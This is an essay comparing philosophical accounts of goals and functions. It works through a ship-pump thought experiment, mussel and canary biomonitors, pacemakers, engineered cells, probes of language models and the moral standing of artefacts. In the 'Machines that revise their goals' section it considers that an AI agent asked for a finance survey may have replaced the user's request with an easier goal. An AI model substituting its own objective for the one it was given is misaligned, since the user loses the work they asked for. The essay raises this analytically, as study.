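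They also complain that behavioural measures confuse lacking a goal with lacking the ability to reach it, and they credit Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, with a possible remedy. Everitt and colleagues define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports a test in which language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements. A separate test checked how well each model could measure a single block. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in building a tower. Most of them scored below 1 for goal-directedness on some tasks, which means they were not using all the ability they had.

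Suppose random pumping would keep the ship within a degree of upright 20 per cent of the time, pumps of this size could achieve at most 80 per cent, and these pumps achieve 65 per cent. Their score is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. Smaller pumps that performed as well as their size allowed would score 1, even if the ship leaned more. The score therefore distinguishes limited capacity from poor use of it very well. But the tester supplies the goal, so the score measures how fully a system serves a purpose that somebody gave it, and a perfect instrument would score 1.

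More recently, *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposed scoring AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The aim is to measure how far a system functions like an intentional actor so that people can be held to account. For that reason, the paper defines intentionality as a profile of behaviour and deliberately sets aside whether a system's purposes are its own.

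### The evolved animats

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that relying on behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then defines the agency it was supposed to be evidence for. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compared animats, simulated creatures with very small brains, that performed equally well but differed inside. Blocks fell one at a time through a grid of 16 by 36 cells, drifting left or right, and an animat had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off.

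Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of the 13, the brain contained feedback loops, while in the other seven, signals passed only from the sensors to the motors.

Albantakis assessed the brains with integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness and was later used to measure how integrated agents are (*Hybrid Life*, 2022). Its central quantity, Φ, is roughly the information a system loses when cut in two at its weakest point. A one-way brain has a Φ of zero because at least one of its parts is unaffected by the rest. In one of the looped brains, two hidden elements constrain each other, so their Φ is above zero. Albantakis counts this pair as an entity with its own boundary, and the one-way brain as a mere cascade of switches.

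An observer can truthfully say that both kinds of animat try to catch small blocks. According to Albantakis, only an integrated system could have a goal from its own point of view, and even these animats are far from having one. Unlike the behavioural scores, this approach can give different results for two systems that perform equally well.

But it does so by assuming integrated information theory. Someone who rejects the theory has no reason to think that a loop between two elements affects whose goal it is. An engineer could add two components to the ship's control box that only switch each other on and off. Part of the box would then have a Φ above zero, but it is hard to see how that would make staying upright the box's own goal.

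Animats evolved more integrated brains when they faced a harder task, catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoiding sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis explains that loops let a brain do more with fewer elements, so integration could reflect a difficult task and a small brain, regardless of whose goal the animat is pursuing.

### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted a measure that does not start from a goal assigned by a scientist, so they treat a system's continued existence as its intrinsic goal. To find how much the system's information about its surroundings contributes to that goal, they imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and check how well the system persists.

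Rocks swapped between fields last just as long, and hurricanes moved to other warm seas are much the same an hour later. But birds that have hidden food and are then moved to a strange forest cannot find their stores, and more of them die. The value can also be negative. A bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled, so its reversed wiring is bad for it by this measure, which does not refer to evolution.

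The ship with pumps may do well on this test. If somebody feeds its control box readings from another ship that is loading on the opposite side, the pumps will increase the lean and may capsize the ship. Information about its lean therefore has value for the ship, provided that the researcher treats the hull and pumps as one system and observes it while the crane is working. For the control box alone, which is bolted to a wall, the same information may have no value until the ship sinks.

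Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the researcher choose the boundary and timescale, though they discuss choosing those that give the highest values. That would restrict the researcher's freedom, but it would not distinguish the ship from the bird, because defenders of the organisational account care whether a system rebuilds its own parts, and the measure only captures whether it lasts.

### The good regulator theorem

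In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. If so, an engineer might be able to find a regulator's goal by finding the model inside it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only some regulators. They prove a different theorem for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and an observer is essential to it.

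The observer first chooses a "good set" of states that count as success. The regulator is good if there are starting states from which it and its surroundings never leave this set. By the theorem, an observer can always describe a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive, and the regulator's goal always remains satisfied according to them.

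Suppose the crane is idle, the pumps remove half of the lean every minute, and the control box stores the latest reading. Let the good set be every lean of up to 5 degrees. A ship that starts at 4 degrees goes to 2, then 1, and never leaves the set. While the box stores a 4, the observer can say that the box believes the ship is leaning 4 degrees. The pumps then remove 2 degrees, the sensor reads 2, and the belief changes to 2, as it would in a person who reasoned correctly.

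The good set specifies what should happen, so Virgo and colleagues do not regard it as a physical property of the system. It may come from a robot's designer or from a biologist's guess about an animal's evolution. Their definition treats a thermostat that warms a room the same way as an organism that warms its own body, so the theorem cannot show which has a goal of its own.

The definition also includes things that do nothing. A doorstop counts as a good regulator of an open door, although the theorem gives it a belief that never changes, which Virgo and colleagues call a trivial model. The passive dial also qualifies if the ship is stable and in a calm harbour, because the ship stays within 5 degrees whatever the needle does. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the same dial has zero goal-directedness with respect to the ship's heel unless somebody acts on its reading.

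Still, the observer cannot choose just any good set. If it contained only heel angles between 3 and 5 degrees, the pumps would soon take the ship out of it, so the observer could not use the theorem to say that staying in that range was the pumps' goal. The ship's behaviour rules out many descriptions but leaves more than one. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set could be the states in which the system still exists. This would assume the organisational account's answer, and they have not worked it out mathematically.

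### Inside trained networks

An engineer can find the setting in the ship's control box because she knows the wiring. A neural network may contain billions of unlabeled numbers, so researchers often train a second program, called a probe, to read information from them.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that a system has to look further ahead when rewards are rare, and that this should leave traces inside it. They trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token, or piece of text, and others from only one random token in each sequence. A probe learned to tell the two kinds apart by their internal activity, even when the copies had been trained on a different set of problems. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but nobody has shown that the copies with rarer feedback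 pursued anything more persistently.

Rajcic and Søgaard got the opposite result in a simpler test. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used probes to try to identify the task from a network's weights, the numbers it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no recognisable signature, because very different weights can do the same job. They admit that the probes could be at fault. Anyone could still identify the task by giving a network some data and watching what it did. The tasks also consisted of sorting points into two groups, which is closer to what the dial does than to what the pumps do.

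Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both approaches. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in grids of different sizes, and used a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of each grid. The probe identified around 70 per cent of the cells correctly and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Like the pumps with the faulty sensor, the model often seemed to pursue its goal competently from wrong information, and it would have scored lower on a purely behavioural measure.

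This does not yet show that the map affects the model's choices. Albantakis similarly warns that an investigator may be able to read information from a brain that the brain itself does not use. To test for an effect, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model had moved. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They leave open whether the map causes the choices, whereas an engineer can settle this for the pumps by turning one knob.

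Another of their tests came closer to finding a goal that the user had not given. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The key is therefore a better candidate for the model's own goal than the square it was told to reach, although picking it up may be only a habit learned from other people's games.

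## Cases on which the views disagree

The crew of a working ship use its pumps, benefit from them and have them repaired, so it is hard to tell which of these facts a view about purpose depends on. In other cases only some of these facts hold, such as at an Italian waterworks where the measuring instrument was a group of live animals.

### Mussels at the waterworks

The waterworks at Ferrara supplies about 250,000 people with water from the river Po. Giari, Vincenzi and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity to selected contaminants in a biological early warning system*, tested a system there that uses eight freshwater mussels to detect pollution. The mussels live in a tank of river water. One half of each shell is fixed to a plastic plate, and the other half moves freely. Each half carries a sensor, and the signal between the two sensors shows how far apart they are. A computer converts this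 distance into a percentage, from 0 for a closed shell to 100 for a fully open one.

The computer raised an alarm if

- at least four of the eight mussels stayed less than 30 per cent open for five minutes,
- the average opening of at least four mussels over half an hour fell by 20 per cent compared with an hour earlier,
- at least four mussels began opening and closing ten times as often as before, or
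- a shell gaped too widely, which usually means that the mussel has died.

For the winter tests, the researchers changed the first rule from four mussels to five, because mussels are less active in cold water.

A closed shell protects a mussel from predators and bad water, but the mussel has to open it again to breathe, feed and spawn, according to *Monitoring Bivalve Behavior and Physiology in the Laboratory and Field*. When a mussel at Ferrara closes its shell, the movement protects the animal and also changes the reading on the operators' screen. The movement therefore serves two compatible purposes. Mussels close their shells partly because doing so protects them, and these eight are in a tank because the movement also warns the operators.

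Most of the views can accept that both the operators and the mussel have purposes. On the feedback view, the mussel has a purpose because it senses the water and acts to reduce its exposure, whereas the computer only sounds an alarm. On the organisational view, the mussel has a goal because closing its shell helps preserve the body that closes it. On the selection view, the reflex has a function because it protected earlier mussels. Jonas could agree that the warning is the operators' purpose and still hold that the mussel has purposes of its own, since it needs food and oxygen.

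On the observer view, one could say either that the mussels are protecting themselves or that they are guarding the city. But these descriptions lead to different predictions, and Giari and colleagues' results are relevant to both. They added seven pollutants to the tank, one at a time. Six caused no alarm at any concentration, even at 25 times the Italian limit for arsenic, 100 times the limit for chromium and 10,000 times the limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. These limits apply to river water that is to be treated for drinking. Only the seventh, a detergent, had an effect. At 100 times its limit, four mussels had closed after half an hour. At half that concentration, the mussels first narrowed their openings, and six or seven were closed from the third hour on.

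The mussels did not close their shells in response to arsenic, which would have surprised anyone who thought they were guarding the city. The missing alarms were a failure for the waterworks, but they were a failure for the mussels only if the chemicals harmed them, which the shell movements alone cannot show. Giari and colleagues also suggest that fixing the shells in place may have kept the mussels under constant stress, and that repeated tests on the same mussels may have changed how they responded.

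The alarm rules may also have been to blame. In an earlier experiment that Giari and colleagues cite, zebra mussels exposed to copper set off an alarm with fixed rules only at 80 micrograms per litre, while more flexible rules detected the effect at 20 and 40. The people who write the rules therefore partly determine what counts as a warning, though they don't determine whether a mussel closes.

The operators look for a pattern across several mussels, not for anything a single mussel does. Tomczak and Dominiak (2015), in *Living Organisms in Water Quality Biomonitoring System*, describe a similar installation in the Polish city of Łódź, where a mussel may stay closed for a dozen hours or so because it is resting. Only a sudden, simultaneous closure by a group counts as a reaction to stress. Each mussel protects itself, and the operators get their measurement by comparing eight animals that,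 as far as anyone knows, are not acting together.

In Warsaw, the alarm goes off only if six of the eight mussels stay closed for more than four minutes and the average opening is below 25 per cent. B2BLocal's *No, mussels don't shut off Warsaw's water supply if they sense toxins* reports that an alarm only leads staff to do more tests, contrary to a popular story that the mussels cut off the city's water. The system started in 2009 and had raised no alarm by early 2025. Like the officer with the ship's alarm, the staff have to make the correction.

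Ferreira-Rodríguez, Beggel and colleagues (2023) report in *Freshwater Mussels as Sentinels for Safe Drinking Water Supply in Europe* that more than 50 Polish treatment plants, which together serve ten million people, monitor their water with mussels. Because many wild species are under threat, they recommend breeding mussels in captivity for this work. Suppose breeders kept only the offspring of mussels that closed in response to arsenic, and did so for many generations. On the selection view, warning people would then be a function of the mussels' own reflex, inherited just as its protective function is. On the organisational view, however, the reflex would work against the mussels if it made them miss meals without protecting them from anything.

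### Canaries in mines

British miners began using canaries to detect carbon monoxide in the late 1800s. Science Museum Group's *Cage for reviving canary, with oxygen cylinder* explains that canaries react to small amounts of the gas sooner than people do. According to Smithsonian Magazine, this is because the way they breathe carries toxins around their bodies faster. Miners who saw a canary show signs of poisoning had time to get out. More than 200 canaries were still working in mines when electronic detectors began to replace them on 30 December 1986, according to Paste's *Today in Science History*.

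Unlike a mussel's closing, which helps the mussel, a canary's collapse does nothing for the canary. The bird collapses because its body can no longer keep itself going, and that is why the collapse is useful to the miners. Collapsing is not one of the bird's goals on any of the five views, although on most of them the bird has other goals. So a living instrument need not be trying to do what its users read from it. The canary resembles the passive dial in this respect, as does a dead mussel with a gaping shell.

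Haldane's rescue cage is a slightly different case. According to the Science and Industry Museum, when the bird showed signs of poisoning, a miner closed the door and opened a valve on an oxygen tank. The bird's collapse led to its own recovery, but only because a person decided to respond to it.

### The abandoned ship

Suppose that the crew abandon the ship forever, leaving the generator running and the reference value at 0. Nobody is left to read the dial. Water leaks into one side and, without the pumps, would tilt the ship another 0.2 degrees every minute. With a gain of 0.5, the pumps hold the tilt at 0.4 degrees until the fuel runs out.

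On the feedback view, the pumps have the same goal as before, because nothing in the control box changed when the last officer left. On Jonas's view, they never had a goal, and the only change is that they no longer serve anyone. On the selection view, they still have the function of levelling the ship, since shipyards install such pumps because earlier ones worked. On the organisational view, they have no goal, because they do not make the hull, the fuel or themselves.

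*A Matter of Time* warns against confusing norms that a system generates for itself with functions that an outside user or an explanation imposes on it. The abandoned pumps generate no norm of their own, and no user now imposes one on them. They fit this contrast only if a past user's decision still sets the standard. That seems right for their function, but the number that user left in the box now controls the pumping.

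Supporters of the observer view would disagree among themselves. A lookout on a passing ship could explain the level deck by saying that the pumps are trying to keep it level. If no ship ever passes, Samengo's version implies that there is no goal. On Dennett's version, the answer depends on whether such a description would have predicted anything, and here the wiring diagram would predict just as well.

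### Pacemakers and engineered cells

When a doctor sets a common type of pacemaker to a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute, the device waits one second after each heartbeat. If the heart beats by itself within that second, the device starts counting again. Otherwise, it sends a small electrical pulse to trigger a beat. A company designs the pacemaker and a doctor chooses its setting, but the patient it keeps alive may know nothing about the design or the setting.

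On the feedback view, the pacemaker is like the ship's pumps, since a stored setting controls what it does. On the instrument view, it serves the purposes of the doctor and the patient. The organisational view is harder to apply. The pulses help to maintain the body, as signals from the heart's natural pacemaker cells do, but the body grows and repairs those cells, whereas a surgeon has to replace the implant when its battery runs down.

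A defender could reply that the patient helps to maintain the pacemaker by staying alive and keeping appointments, but that loop, like the one that included the ship's crew and the shipyard, depends on people who already have goals. It seems better to say that the pacemaker contributes to the body's self-maintenance without being maintained by the body. By contrast, a transplanted heart can have its function in the recipient on the organisational view, because the recipient's body feeds it and repairs some of its damage, even though another body grew it.

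To treat certain blood cancers, doctors take immune cells from a patient, add a gene for a receptor that recognises a marker on the cancer cells, and return the altered cells to the patient's blood. The cells make the receptor themselves, live on nutrients from the body, and multiply when they meet the marker. People designed the receptor, but it belongs to a living cell and helps to maintain the body that feeds the cell.

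Doctors can alter a patient's cell so that it carries a designed receptor, which binds a particular marker. On the organisational view, this receptor can have a function in the body even though people outside the body designed it. It can also have one on the selection view, because engineers kept the design because it worked, and because cells whose receptors bind the marker leave more copies of themselves inside the patient. On the instrument view, the receptor serves the doctors' purpose, but the cell already had needs before they altered it.

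It is less clear whether the goal of killing cancer cells belongs to the immune cell or to the patient's body. Once the cancer is gone, many of the engineered cells die because they no longer encounter the marker. Killing the cancer helps the patient rather than the cells, much as a honeybee's sting helps the hive rather than the bee.

All such cells began as natural ones. *A Matter of Time* points out that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Such a cell would be a good test, because people would have designed all of its organisation. If it would fall apart without food, Jonas could hardly deny that it had purposes merely because it came from a laboratory.

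### Machines that maintain themselves

A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charger when its battery is low, but its owner pays for the electricity. A robot could instead get its power from its surroundings. *Freshwater organisms potentially useful as biosensors and power-generation mediators in biohybrid robotics* considers which living things could sense conditions or help generate power for robots in lakes, and suggests attaching sensors to mussels, much as the Polish waterworks do. But finding energy is only part of what an organism does. A buoy with a solar panel gets its own energy but can't repair itself when it rusts.

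Suppose the abandoned ship also has an automatic workshop that makes spare parts for the pumps but eventually wears out. If the workshop could also make all of its own parts from scrap metal and seawater, the ship would come close to organisational closure. Anyone who holds that such closure gives a system goals would then have to accept that the ship had a goal of its own, to stay in existence.

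Even if staying in existence is the ship's own goal, its other goals would not all be its own. If the workshop stops working when the deck tilts by more than 15 degrees, keeping level helps the ship rebuild itself. But if the workshop runs equally well at any angle, and an officer chose to keep the ship level for the passengers' comfort, then keeping level is still the officer's goal.

*A Matter of Time* separates four conditions that such a machine might meet independently. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible, and goal-directed if it acts in ways that favour its continued existence. Agency also requires it to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. Open-endedness requires it to rebuild the measurements, abilities and norms that determine what counts as its future survival. The ship with the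 workshop might be autonomous without anticipating anything, while pumps that start before the crane lowers its load anticipate a change but do not rebuild anything.

### Machines that revise their goals

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues that AI agents are beginning to have purposes because they can revise their own goals. The paper calls this "synthetic teleology" and describes it with an equation:

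Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δₜ, Eₜ)

G is the system's goal, S is what it senses of its surroundings, Δ is the gap between the goal and the situation, and E is a set of constraints such as safety rules and time limits. The function f turns the current goal into the next one.

The paper's main example is an agent whose goal is to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches databases and finds few papers, so its evaluation module reports a large gap. The agent then changes its goal to a general survey with a subsection on finance. Haidemariam takes this to show that the agent has revised its objective and not only its actions.

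The change has at least two interpretations. The agent may have been trying to write a useful survey all along and changed only the means, as the pumps move more water when the ship leans further. Or it may have replaced what the user had asked for with something easier. In either case, somebody supplied the first goal, the constraints and the rule for revising goals.

The ship's pumps show why revising a goal is not enough to make it the system's own. Suppose that a crane is adding 2 degrees of lean a minute, and that with r at 0 and a gain of 0.5 the ship has settled at 4 degrees. An engineer now adds a rule that moves the reference a tenth of the way towards the actual tilt every minute:

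new r = r + 0.1(x − r)

The gap between the tilt and the reference falls from 4 degrees to 3.6, then 3.44, and settles at about 3.33. But the reference now rises by a third of a degree every minute, and the ship leans further with it. After an hour the reference is about 20 degrees and the ship is leaning by more than 23. The machine has revised its goal 60 times only by following the engineer's rule, which is tipping the ship towards a capsize.

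Haidemariam proposes several measures of purposiveness, including teleological coherence, which is the correlation between the gap and the size of the change in the goal, provided that the changes make the gap smaller. These pumps would score a perfect 1 because every change is exactly a tenth of the gap. They would do poorly on another measure, goal persistence, which requires the goal to stay close to the intended one after a disturbance, but someone has to specify which goal was intended. A measure of how often revisions break the constraints would also expose the problem if the constraints included a maximum angle of heel.

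Synthetic teleology is partly a description of existing systems, but mostly a programme for research. Haidemariam cites language-model agents such as AutoGPT and Voyager, which already break tasks into smaller ones, assess their own results and change their plans. The proposed measures and benchmark tasks are meant to establish whether these abilities amount to purposes of the agents' own. Haidemariam is also more cautious than the term suggests, writing that such systems operate "as if they possessed intrinsic goals" and tracing their purposes to designers, users and institutions as well as to the systems' own revisions.

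*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that starts with no notion of goals. The program records what it does, such as moving a block from one place to another, and learns which results its behaviour could be interpreted as aiming at. It then explains its own earlier actions as steps towards those results.

Such a program is its own observer, so on the observer view its goals no longer depend on anyone else's description. But Botelho and colleagues accept that a system may see itself as having goals that do not determine its behaviour. They say a program has "adopted" such goals only if it then acts because of them. They also reject the argument that only living things can have motives, arguing that a bacterium follows natural laws as strictly as a program follows its instructions. This shows that following rules does not prevent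 a system from having goals, but it does not answer Jonas's point about need.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether, on each view, the system has a goal or function of its own in the behaviour described. The observer column follows Dennett's version, so it shows whether talk of a goal would help someone predict the behaviour.

| Case | Feedback: does a reference steer it? | Instrument: does it need the result itself? | Organisational: does it help maintain what produces it? | Selection: do past effects explain it? | Observer: does a goal help to predict it? |
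|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mussel closing | Yes, if it acts on what it senses | Yes, but the warning is for the operators | Yes | Yes, by inheritance | Yes |
| Canary collapsing | No | No, it is useful only to the miners | No, its body is failing | No | No |
| Abandoned pumps | Yes | No | No | A function, from earlier pumps | Hardly |
| Pacemaker | Yes | No, the patient needs it | No, the body does not rebuild it | A function, from its design | Hardly |
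| Engineered immune cell | Probably | The cell has needs, but the doctors chose its task | Yes, as part of the body | Yes, from design and from growth in the body | Often |
| Ship that rebuilds itself | Yes | Yes, if it really needs anything | Yes | A function, from its design | Often |
| Agent that revises its goals | Yes | No | No | A function, from design and perhaps learning | Yes |

### Beneficiaries, origins and risk

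Much of the disagreement is about whether a goal needs a beneficiary. Suppose gulls nest on the abandoned ship, and the level deck keeps their eggs from rolling into the sea. The pumps now benefit the gulls, but the gulls did not build them and do not use them, and the pumps would work the same way if the gulls left. Similarly, after a patient dies, a pacemaker can keep sending pulses to a heart that no longer responds. These cases suggest that a machine can regulate something without doing anyone any good. A goal needs a beneficiary only if "goal" means a result that is good for someone, which is what Jonas and Bedau care about.

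The views also disagree about whether it matters where a goal came from. Engineers gave the immune cell its receptor, but the cell now makes and uses it as it does its natural ones, so a goal from outside seems able to become a system's own. A goal also doesn't become a system's own just because nobody outside chose it. If lightning strikes the abandoned ship and changes the reference from 0 to 7, the pumps will hold the ship near 7 degrees, but the 7 is no more the ship's own goal than the officer's 0 was. As with Dennett's robot, a goal's origin seems to matter less than what the system does with it.

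The remaining question is whether the system must be at risk if it fails. Jaeger and colleagues think that a system must be fragile and mortal to have real motivation. But an engineer could make the control box fragile by attaching an explosive charge that goes off if the ship leans by more than 20 degrees. Failure would then endanger the box, but the box would still work exactly as before. It is hard to believe that the explosive would give it a goal.

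A mussel also seems to keep its goals when its keepers protect it. The tank in Łódź is dark, quiet and supplied with oxygen, and the staff return the animals to their lakes after three months. Even there, a mussel that permanently stopped feeding and breathing would decay. The organisational view requires this kind of risk, in which the system's own activity keeps it from decaying. The ship with the workshop would face it too, because it would wear out if it stopped replacing its parts. The agent writing the survey does not, because its program stays intact on the disk whether or not it finishes.

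## Whether a thing without goals of its own can be harmed

If a vandal smashes the dial on the bridge, the crew loses an instrument. If the vandal crushes one of the mussels at Ferrara, the waterworks loses an instrument, but the mussel is harmed too. Smashing the dial on the abandoned ship, where nobody reads it, seems to harm no one, whereas crushing a wild mussel that nobody uses still harms the mussel. If a thing has only its users' purposes, it seems that only its users can lose anything when it breaks, which is one reason people care where a goal comes from.

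Environmental philosophers say that a being has a good of its own if things can go well or badly for it, regardless of how this affects anyone else. Many argue that organisms have such a good because they have goals, and that people should therefore take it into account. Pain is enough to explain why kicking a dog harms it, so the dog's case doesn't need this argument. A tree presumably feels nothing, so the case that it can be harmed has to rest on something other than pain.

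### Trees, sailors and a cat

*The Ethics of the Environment* (Attfield, 2008) reprints two essays that make this case. In one, from 1981, the philosopher Paul Taylor (not the Taylor who wrote about the compass needle) points out that a bulldozer can harm a tree by crushing its roots and a gardener can benefit it by watering it, although trees have no desires. He calls each organism a "teleological center of life", a unified system of activities directed towards its own preservation and well-being. Someone who knows what those activities aim at can judge events from the tree's standpoint without imagining that the tree is aware of them.

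Taylor does not think this settles how people should treat trees, because one can say without contradiction that a tree has a good and that its good deserves no weight. He bases his case for respecting nature on a view of humans as one species among many, dependent on the others and not superior to them. He admits that nobody can prove this view true. He also leaves open whether self-regulating machines have a good of their own, so his theory does not settle the case of the ship's pumps.

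In the other essay, the philosopher Gary Varner argues from the interests of people to those of plants. On a common theory, something is in a person's interests if she wants it, or would want it if she were well informed and gave equal weight to every stage of her life. By the nineteenth century, British sailors carried citrus fruit to prevent scurvy, but nobody knew that they needed about 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day. Even sailors who knew the best science of the time would not have wanted vitamin C, yet getting it was surely in their interests.

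Varner's cat, Nanci, wants to go outdoors, where she could catch feline leukaemia virus. She could never understand the risk, so it makes no sense to ask what she would want if she did. Staying inside still serves some interest of hers. Varner concludes that sailors and cats have an interest in meeting their biological needs, whatever they want. Plants have biological needs too, so he thinks they also have interests.

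But the sailors wanted to stay alive and healthy, and vitamin C was a means to that. An infected cat would feel ill. In both cases, the individual minds what happens when the need is not met. The examples show that a being can have an interest in something it knows nothing about. They don't show that a need matters even when nobody will ever mind, which Varner has to show for plants.

In his other argument, Varner imagines a choice between creating a lifeless world and creating one full of plants, neither of which any conscious being will ever live in or know about. He feels certain that the world with plants is better, but he left the argument out of his 1998 book because he doubted it would persuade anyone who did not already more or less agree. Someone who shares his preference may be responding to the beauty of the imagined world rather than to the good of each plant. G. E. Moore, whose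 thought experiment Varner adapted, used it to argue that beauty has value even if nobody sees it.

### Whether a thermostat has a good

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler think that such defences of plants prove more than most of their supporters want. They start from the selection view, on which a flower's nectar is for attracting pollinators. Their argument about plants then runs:

1. Natural selection preserved a plant's parts because of what those parts did.
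2. A thing whose parts have this kind of history is goal-directed.
3. A goal-directed thing has a good of its own, which consists in whatever helps it reach its goals.

People also select the parts of machines for what those parts do. A car has wheels because wheels let it travel, and a thermos has a lid because lids keep the contents hot. By the same reasoning, cars, thermostats and nearly all other artefacts have a good of their own.

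Basl and Sandler look for a difference that would exclude the thermostat but not the plant, and they reject each one they consider. Saying that the plant is alive does not explain why being alive matters. Some machines also respond to damage and disturbance, as a computer does when it speeds up its fan or quarantines an infected file. A natural origin seems unnecessary. If biologists built a bacterium with only the genes it needed to survive, repair itself and reproduce, taking away its food would still be bad for it.

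Basl and Sandler conclude that artefacts do have a good of their own. If so, either thermostats deserve some moral consideration, or having a good of one's own is not enough to deserve it. Basl and Sandler hold that having such a good is necessary for moral consideration but not sufficient, so people might not owe a thermostat anything.

This conclusion stretches the word "good" a long way, since even the passive dial would have a good. Melting would be good for the fuse in the ship's control box, because the fuse is there to melt when the current surges. Basl and Sandler could compare the fuse to a salmon that spawns and dies, but it is not obvious that spawning does the individual salmon any good. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, argues more generally that helping an organism's parts do what selection favoured is not the same as benefiting the organism.

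The organisational view excludes the dial and the fuse, because neither helps to rebuild itself. Sune Holm adopted this view in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* because Varner's account, which bases biological needs on evolutionary history, implies that a cell made from scratch in a laboratory would have no interests. Basl replies by defending the selection view in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*. He thinks laboratory-made organisms should instead lead philosophers to reconsider the assumption that organisms have interests and artefacts do not.

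Holm's approach allows nonliving things to have interests. A ship that rebuilt its own parts would have them, and Holm and others have argued that flames and hurricanes may have a good of their own. If flames do, blowing out a candle harms the flame. If that harm does not matter morally, then having a good that comes from self-maintenance is not enough to warrant moral consideration.

### The car that needs oil

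Almost all environmental ethicists deny that artefacts deserve moral consideration, according to *Consider the Xenobot*. One common reason, summarised in the university lecture notes *Paul Taylor*, is that a car's need for oil is really its owner's need. This reasoning applies Jonas's contrast between serving a purpose and having one.

The reply works well for the dial. If nobody cares how far the ship leans, nobody loses anything when the needle sticks. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg said much the same about plants, because he thought human interests assign their functions. Anyone who uses the reply against cars therefore has to explain why it does not also apply to trees.

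Basl and Sandler distinguish two things the reply could mean. The first is that the car has its ends because of other people's intentions. But if parents shape their daughter's genes and upbringing so that she will want to be a musician, the goal is still hers. The second is that people made the car in order to use it. But people bred blueberry bushes for their fruit, and alkaline soil, which stunts the bushes and makes them prone to disease, is still bad for the bushes as well as for the growers.

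These examples show that a thing can have a good of its own even if someone else designed it or uses it, but they do not show that a car has one. The daughter wants to play music, and the bush grows and repairs itself. A car does neither, so the case that it has a good of its own depends on the argument from selection.

Basl and Sandler add that if humans died out, sitting in water would still seem bad for our cast-iron pans. However, people also say that acid rain is bad for limestone cliffs, which nobody selected for any purpose. Such remarks may mean only that the thing will decay. Salt water will make the abandoned ship's pumps worse at pumping, but getting worse at a job is not always the same as being worse off. A person who hates her job, for example, may get worse at it without being worse off.

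### The requirement of feeling

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being without feelings has no interests, because it cannot care what happens to it. Basl and Sandler answer that something can be in a being's interest even if the being takes no interest in it. Sailors with scurvy, for example, took no interest in vitamin C because they had never heard of it, but getting it was in their interest. Someone who agrees with Singer about morality can accept this distinction and still hold that damage matters morally only when it happens to a being that can feel.

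On this view, showing that a system has a goal of its own does not establish whether harming it matters. Closing its shell may well be a mussel's own goal, but whether crushing the mussel wrongs it depends on whether mussels feel anything.

A system might also suffer while working towards somebody else's goal. Suppose the ship's control box felt pain whenever the sensor's reading differed from the setting. The pumps never bring the reading to that setting while the crane is loading, so the box would be in pain until the crane stopped. Leaving it switched on for no good reason would be cruel, even though an officer chose the setting. The box would then arguably have a goal of its own, to stop the pain, but it would have that goal because it could feel, regardless of who chose the setting.

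One objection to requiring feeling is that it implies that killing a tree for fun does the tree no wrong. In practice, Varner's position differs less from Singer's than this example suggests, because Varner ranks some interests above others. He ranks a career above a desire to eat, for example, because a career requires satisfying countless such desires, while satisfying any one of them does not require a career. He uses this ranking to argue that human interests can outweigh those of plants and microbes, so he can pull up radishes and take antibiotics without guilt.

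### Self-maintenance and the feelings of machines

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies ideas about self-maintenance to chatbots, which some people, apparently including Dawkins, suspect of being conscious. He argues that organisms have values because they must keep producing their own parts and may fail. Natural selection gave them internal mechanisms that anticipate failure, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A large language model does not produce its own parts. A data centre's staff and equipment keep it running, and its goals come from its users. Heylighen concludes that it has no goals of its own and cannot suffer, and that worries about its suffering "can be safely dismissed for the time being".

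Heylighen's conclusion about suffering depends on the premise that only a system that produces itself, and is at risk of failing, can feel. He comes close to making this true by definition, because he defines having feelings as experiencing situations as affecting one's own life. Someone who thinks feeling depends on how a system processes information could accept everything he says about data centres and still have no reason to accept his conclusion.

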